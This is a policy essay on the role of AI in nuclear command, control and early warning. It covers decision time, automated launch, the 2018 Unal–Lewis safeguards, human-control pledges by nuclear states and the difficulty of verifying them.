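Perroots received fuller information later, but a leader facing a missile warning could not wait for it. Decision time is how many minutes a leader has after a warning to respond before the reported missiles land. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that some nuclear decisions might allow days or weeks of deliberation. Launching on warning, which means firing before any incoming missile has hit, may allow only minutes.

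A leader gets the flight time of the missiles, minus the time it takes to detect and confirm the launch, minus the time it takes to send an order and carry it out. With round numbers chosen purely for illustration, a 30-minute flight, 8 minutes of confirmation and 7 minutes for the order leave 15 minutes:

$$30 - 8 - 7 = 15$$

Software that cut confirmation to 3 minutes would raise the decision time to 20 minutes. Such software could add at most the 8 minutes that confirmation takes, because it does not slow the missiles. If a submarine fired from close by and the missile's flight lasted only 12 minutes, the original delays would leave no time to decide, and the faster software would leave 2 minutes.

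The leader might not be able to use the extra minutes to think. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial from September 2026, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to process information faster to gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage". That advantage comes from acting before the other side does, so commanders may use the saved time to act sooner. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, add that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. A leader with 20 minutes and hundreds of reports to read may therefore be worse off than one with 15 minutes and only a few reports.

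AI could also put leaders under time pressure they don't face now. A leader whose submarines will survive an attack can wait to see whether the warning is real. Shanahan worries about AI that could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, because a government that expects to lose them has a reason to fire first. There is no public data on how these effects would balance out. But leaders would gain a few minutes at most, so AI seems unlikely to give them meaningfully more usable time unless their state also stops planning to launch on warning.

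### Pre-delegation and automated launch

Pre-delegation solves the shortage of time by making the decision before anyone knows what the warning will look like. Unal and Lewis oppose it both because they value human judgement and because of how complicated systems fail. Citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, they describe nuclear weapons systems as tightly coupled, so a failure in one part can spread before anyone has time to step in. They add that a system that works as intended in normal conditions may respond differently under stress. A machine with authority to launch would have to work properly in a nuclear crisis, but nobody can test it in one beforehand.

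They also expected more automation to encourage escalation and an arms race, but gave little argument for this. They did not discuss the case for automated launch, which deserves an answer.

The usual argument for automating nuclear command is that a country that fears a strike on its leaders may want a system like the Soviet Perimeter so that it can still retaliate. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs one. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

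Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested a more aggressive use. They surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imagined crisis in 2030. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that Russian leaders would decide whether to carry out the threat. Others read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

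Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made MPs 9 points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer.

The result for the public looks solid, but the result for MPs is much less reliable. If half of the MPs saw each version, each group had only about 50 people, and chance alone could easily produce a 9-point gap. The respondents also assumed that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its rivals of that without showing them the source code, and it would have an incentive to bluff.

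Even if the threat works, the imagined system launches when Russian early warning sensors report a NATO intervention, so a false report would start a nuclear war with nobody able to question it. Lewis worries most about this failure. Making the threat more credible makes the problem worse, because it means removing the people who could stop the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves conclude that NATO countries should not build such systems.

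Leaders have selfish reasons to agree not to hand the launch decision to a machine. They would be giving up their greatest power to something that might malfunction or be hacked by an enemy. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to do this, and points to China's Chairman Responsibility System, which concentrates military authority in Xi Jinping. Schwartz and Horowitz note, however, that an autocrat who distrusts his generals might prefer a machine to them, or at least his enemies might think so.

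Leaders' reluctance probably protects strongly against automated launch in peacetime, but less so when a government is losing a war.

### The 2018 safeguards

Unal and Lewis made their recommendations mainly with cyberattacks in mind, but most of them would also help against an honest mistake by a machine-learning system. These are the ones that bear on a launch decision, with the failure that each addresses:

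- More time for the decision. Without it, a leader may act on a false warning before anyone has corrected it. Unal and Lewis do not say where the time would come from. The obvious source is a policy of waiting until a strike has landed, which requires forces that can survive one.
- More people responsible for the decision. A single person may misjudge, as the captain of B-59 did.
- Varied intelligence sources, including information from allies. If an intruder has corrupted the warning feeds, comparing them with each other may not reveal it, and leaders need something from outside.
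- Analogue as well as digital routes for command. Otherwise one software fault or attack could cut every route at once. This protects the order more than the warning, because an analogue line will carry a false report perfectly well.
- Security from the design stage onwards. A supplier may deliver a computer chip that someone has already tampered with, and keeping a system off the internet is not enough. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's isolated nuclear centrifuges on a thumb drive.
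- Hotlines between governments for cyber incidents. A state that discovers an intruder during a crisis may assume that an attack has begun, and a call gives it another way to find out.
- Exercises that leaders attend themselves. A president who sends a deputy will face doubtful data and a short deadline for the first time in a real crisis. Unal and Lewis want leaders to learn in advance how far they can trust their systems.

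Unal and Lewis's best evidence supports testing. In 1997 the US National Security Agency ran an exercise, Eligible Receiver, which showed that attackers could get into the military's telecommunications through commercial software. The military then bought intrusion detectors, which helped it spot a real attack within months.

The other measures have less support, and more preparation is needed than the paper implies. Unal and Lewis count at least 18 scenarios in which one of the nine nuclear-armed states attacks another, but this counts each state only once as attacker and once as defender. Nine possible attackers with eight possible targets each make 72 pairings, although many are far-fetched.

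Hotlines may matter more now than they did in 2018. The Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, and the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a set of remarks from July 2026, warns that a government could then interpret a cyberattack on its conventional forces as a threat to its nuclear arsenal. The nearest recent equivalent to the 2018 proposal is the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But an AI safety channel would not necessarily cover an intrusion into a nuclear network, and either side could lie over any hotline.

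The safeguards also conflict with each other. Unal and Lewis recommend, in consecutive sentences, more time and more people, but don't mention that adding people takes time. Each extra person needs a briefing and a chance to object, which is difficult in 15 minutes.

Requiring more people to agree can also block a justified response. Suppose each person would wrongly accept a particular false alarm half the time and recognise a real attack 90% of the time. If three people must all agree, and they judge independently, the chance that they accept the false alarm falls to 12.5%, but the chance that they all recognise a real attack falls to about 73%. Someone who thinks accidental war is the main danger will accept that trade, but a planner who worries about deterrence may not.

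The benefit disappears if the three people are not independent. Three officials who read the same AI-generated summary may all make the same mistake. More people would therefore help most if they looked at different evidence, which is another reason to want varied sources. If software does save a few minutes, letting more people examine the evidence would be a good use of that time.

### What governments have promised

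Since 2022, governments have mostly concentrated on promising human control, though their promises differ in what they cover. The wording of the first four promises in this table comes from the Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the group last reviewed in July 2026.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning? |
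|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, as worded |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US law for fiscal year 2025 | Execution of the president's decisions | No |
| US report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, as worded |
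| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as reported | Military decisions that use AI | Unclear |

The commitment to human control includes actions "informing" a decision, so it should cover early warning and intelligence, where Lewis expects false data to cause harm. The statement by Biden and Xi is narrower, but it has the advantage of including China.

The 2022 promise has its own weakness because, as Shanahan points out, the three governments did not mention AI in it. American officials put the same language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons. The broad wording returned in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

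In June 2025 Messmer proposed that all nuclear-armed states join the Biden–Xi agreement or make their own statements. Several have since made statements. China said in November 2025 that weapons systems must remain under human control, and India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

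The terms of the latest agreement between the US and China on military AI are unclear. On 20 November 2026, after the talks in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a much narrower understanding about major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Until it does, the 2024 text is the better guide to what Washington and Beijing have jointly accepted.

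The only newer development came on 4 December 2026, when the states that have joined the ban on nuclear weapons, none of which is nuclear-armed, called for human control.

### What the promises leave open

The American report of May 2026 promises to keep a human "in the loop". The other governments speak of human control or judgement, although the Arms Control Association also uses "in the loop" as shorthand for their promises. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of the phrase covers weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. This definition fits a launch reasonably well, but it is hard to apply to a warning centre, where nobody selects a target and what matters is how much of the assessment a person has checked. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no agreed definitions for nuclear operations and no active talks between the major nuclear powers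 on putting the principle into practice. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that would turn the principle into operational safeguards.

Williams makes a similar point for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. She thinks it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-written assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that they have to rely on it. A president in this position would still satisfy the Biden–Xi statement.

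Observers disagree about how close any country is to this point. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. A year later, the Arms Control Association's editorial described the three largest nuclear powers as racing to put AI into their command systems. Secrecy makes it hard to say who is right. But Shanahan quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", which suggests that AI will at least be used for decision support.

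New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a reasonable case for decision support. A president now has a few minutes to decide. Software that estimated the military effects and civilian deaths of several tailored options could allow a more careful decision in that time, even if it was worse than having many advisers and several days.

An experiment that Slovic and Lin describe gives some reason for caution. Researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults whether they would support a nuclear strike on a city to shorten an imagined ground war with Iran. Support was 31.6% among people told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6% among a separate group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic, a psychologist, uses the term "psychic numbing" for this failure of feeling to keep up with numbers.

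The researchers then showed people both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%, apparently because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate. So a list of options can make people more careful about which weapon to use but also more willing to use one. No AI was involved, and the participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a president would decide. But the casualty figures they saw were all accurate within the story, so better data would not have removed the effect. A rule that a person must decide would not have removed it either.

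Two proposals would partly fill the gap. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so that leaders at least know when it has been used. Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks for ways its systems could cause accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both proposals fit well with Unal and Lewis's wish for leaders to know how uncertain their information is, and neither requires a rival's agreement.

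### The 2023 comment and the problem of checking

A rival is more likely to trust a promise it can check. Lewis has written about checking AI, though not in nuclear command, control and early warning. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, June 2023) responds to proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Lewis's co-author, Yasmin Afina, was a researcher at UNIDIR, the institute Lewis once directed.

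They wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI", and that fear of such a risk was distracting people from harms already under way, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. Nuclear weapons were known early on to pose an existential risk. They wrote that fewer than 100 weapons would be enough to destroy the conditions for human habitation, which is a much stronger claim than their argument needs.

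Afina and Lewis argued against the IAEA model on technical grounds. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of these materials. AI is mostly software, has many uses and spreads easily, so inspectors would have nothing similar to detect. Afina and Lewis preferred staged releases with audits, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, and an international body that gathers evidence, as the UN's climate panel does.

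Afina and Lewis made their judgement about existential risk in mid-2023, and it describes AI as it was then, not as it is now. In September 2026, Williams wrote that governments were embedding AI agents, which plan and act with little human control, in core functions. In the same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people at the leading companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Such concerns are much harder to dismiss as a distraction than they were in 2023, although a warning like Coxon's is not the hard evidence that Afina and Lewis asked for.

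Lewis's worry about nuclear command does not depend on whether AI itself could threaten the species. Afina and Lewis accepted that relying too heavily on AI in critical infrastructure could create serious vulnerabilities, though not a catastrophe for the species. In a nuclear warning system, however, a fairly ordinary software error could contribute to a catastrophe, because the weapons supply the destructive power.

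They do not discuss nuclear command, so any lesson for the pledges is an inference, and a discouraging one. A state could show inspectors one program and run another, or change the program after they leave. Schwartz and Horowitz, who would like a binding ban on automated launch, concede that verifying it might be impossible. They think a public commitment would still give states more to lose by cheating, particularly if each country also wrote it into domestic law.

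A promise about launch would be easier to check than one about warning. If a launch requires a crew to turn keys by hand, an inspector could in principle examine the equipment and watch a drill, although no nuclear state is likely to allow this soon. Warning involves no such physical step, so the inspector would need to know how far an officer had relied on a program's assessment, which even the officer might not know.
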